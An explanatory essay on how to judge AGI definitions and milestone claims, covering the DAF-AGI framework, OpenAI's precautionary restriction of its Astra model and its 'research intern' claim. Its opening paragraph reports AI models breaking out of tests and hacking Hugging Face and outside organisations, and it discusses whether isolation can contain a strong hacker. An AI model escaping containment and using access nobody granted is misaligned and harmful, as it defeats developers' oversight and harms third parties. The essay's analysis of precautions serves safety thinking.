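The incidents of July 2026 are some evidence against this view. An unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got out of a test and hacked outside organisations. Nobody had decided to give these systems that access. They got it because they were good at hacking, so their capability gave them power. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, as the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science about the OpenAI case, that the developers had failed to isolate the system properly. That seems right, but isolation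 that contains a weak hacker may not contain a strong one. Developers therefore need to know when a model becomes capable enough to defeat their existing precautions, and reaching that level is a milestone in the ordinary sense.

They accept something close to this for recursive self-improvement, since they want early warning systems for it, but they don't think definitions of AGI would provide the warning. The evidence so far supports them. However, they go too far in claiming that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on such a declaration, though only because the two companies had put that condition in a contract.

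The idea of generality has also been useful for making predictions. People who had long talked about general systems had at least imagined that one language model might learn to translate, write code and do mathematics, which would have surprised anyone who expected AI to remain a collection of separate programs. This is a reason to keep using generality to describe where AI is heading, even if there is no single point at which AI becomes general.

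### Who wrote the definition

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI. Aguilera Briones makes such incentives part of how to assess a definition. His framework, DAF-AGI, rates a definition as high, partial or low on five questions:

1. **Test:** could competent people apply it and agree on the result?
2. **Breadth:** does it require success across very different fields, fixed beforehand, or on tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
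3. **Autonomy:** does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
4. **Comparison:** does it say exactly whom or what the system has to match?
5. **Stability:** will the rule mean the same thing later?

A separate audit then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a yes or a no, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't score the audit, so that a technically good definition won't hide a conflict of interest and a conflict of interest won't be taken as proof that a definition is wrong.

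| Type of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic, as in OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten human abilities, by Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
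| Learning new skills, by Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework is most useful for exposing claims that leave out something important. Aguilera Briones applies it to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. Hendrycks and his colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require AI to match that adult across all ten abilities, whereas whoever makes this claim can choose the tasks. Someone who hears only "well-educated adult" could easily think that current AI had met the harder standard.

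The framework doesn't determine which good definition to use. The last two rows have identical ratings, but one definition is about a whole range of abilities and the other is about learning efficiently, so a model could satisfy one and fail the other. Aguilera Briones thinks public institutions should choose the definition, and should be able to contest and revise one that a foreign company wrote.

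The ratings are also one person's judgement, since Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether independent scorers would agree with him, which is a weakness by the standards of his own audit. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC Prize competition scored 24 percent on an earlier version of the test, so his verdicts on AI systems are out of date even if the method is sound.

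His most useful point may be that a definition can only be good for a particular purpose. He scored definitions on how well they would support a public ruling. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate more vagueness than a court can, and forecasters need a definition they can connect to measurable trends. A definition that triggers safety measures has to allow false alarms, because waiting until everyone is sure could defeat its purpose.

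### Acting before anyone is sure

Suppose that a precaution costs *c*, and that going without it would cost *L* if an AI model turned out to be dangerous. If the precaution would prevent that loss, it is worth taking whenever the probability of danger is greater than

*c* / *L*

If the loss would be 50 times as large as the cost of the precaution, a developer should act even when the probability that the milestone has been reached is only 2 percent. That is too little evidence to announce a scientific discovery, but it can be enough to justify restricting access to a model.

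OpenAI did something like this with Astra. On 7 August 2026, before releasing the model, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. It had only preliminary evidence, but it restricted work on Astra to research environments with higher security. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion, the model would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls.

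The restrictions didn't slow OpenAI's research as a whole by much. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while the computing power assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI says that this rise made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Those figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A threshold that applies to one model can restrict that model while leaving the company free to move ahead with others.

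"Cannot rule out" is also a very easy standard to meet, because it is hard to prove that a capable model lacks an ability that a better prompt or better software might bring out. At a threshold of 2 percent, as many as 49 alarms in 50 could be false, and staff or the public may start to ignore them. A developer burdened by every false alarm will also be tempted to conclude that it can rule the danger out. In August the same company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what to do.

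An alarm of this kind does not show whether AI has reached a milestone. A regulator could require extra security for any model that might be able to attack a power grid without deciding whether the model was AGI.

### Judging a new claim

A reader who sees a headline about a milestone can get quite far with five steps:

1. Restate the claim without its impressive word.
2. Check whether the criterion was on record before the result.
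3. Compare the evidence with the criterion, and look for a result that would have counted as failure.
4. Find out who did the measuring and whether anyone else can repeat it.
5. Decide what you need the answer for, and how sure you have to be.

For example, the claim that OpenAI has a research intern can be restated without the word "intern": OpenAI has a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Many people would expect more of an intern, who might have to work out what the task is.

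Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. But "intern-level" left a lot of room for interpretation, and Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

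Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI. In mid-August its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A large bill might even mean the agents waste effort.

The success rates, which are more relevant, generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict a claim about work "under human direction", but a task of a few days is longer than these. If a 24-hour task is like four six-hour tasks in a row, and each has an even chance of needing help, the agent would finish it unaided only about 6 percent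 of the time. OpenAI didn't name a success rate below which it would have missed its goal, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure.

OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because it depends on the company's internal records. But OpenAI calls its methods preliminary and wants the law to require companies to track such progress publicly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of growing dangers that same weekend and called on AI companies to slow down. These are reasons not to see the announcement as only an advertisement.

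The claim is probably true as OpenAI worded it, at least for some tasks. An investor who wants to know whether AI agents are helping OpenAI's researchers can reasonably conclude that they are. A university deciding whether to stop hiring research assistants has no good evidence that the system could replace them, so it should ask for a trial on its own projects. A government worried about self-improving AI can send someone to check OpenAI's figures without first settling what counts as an intern.
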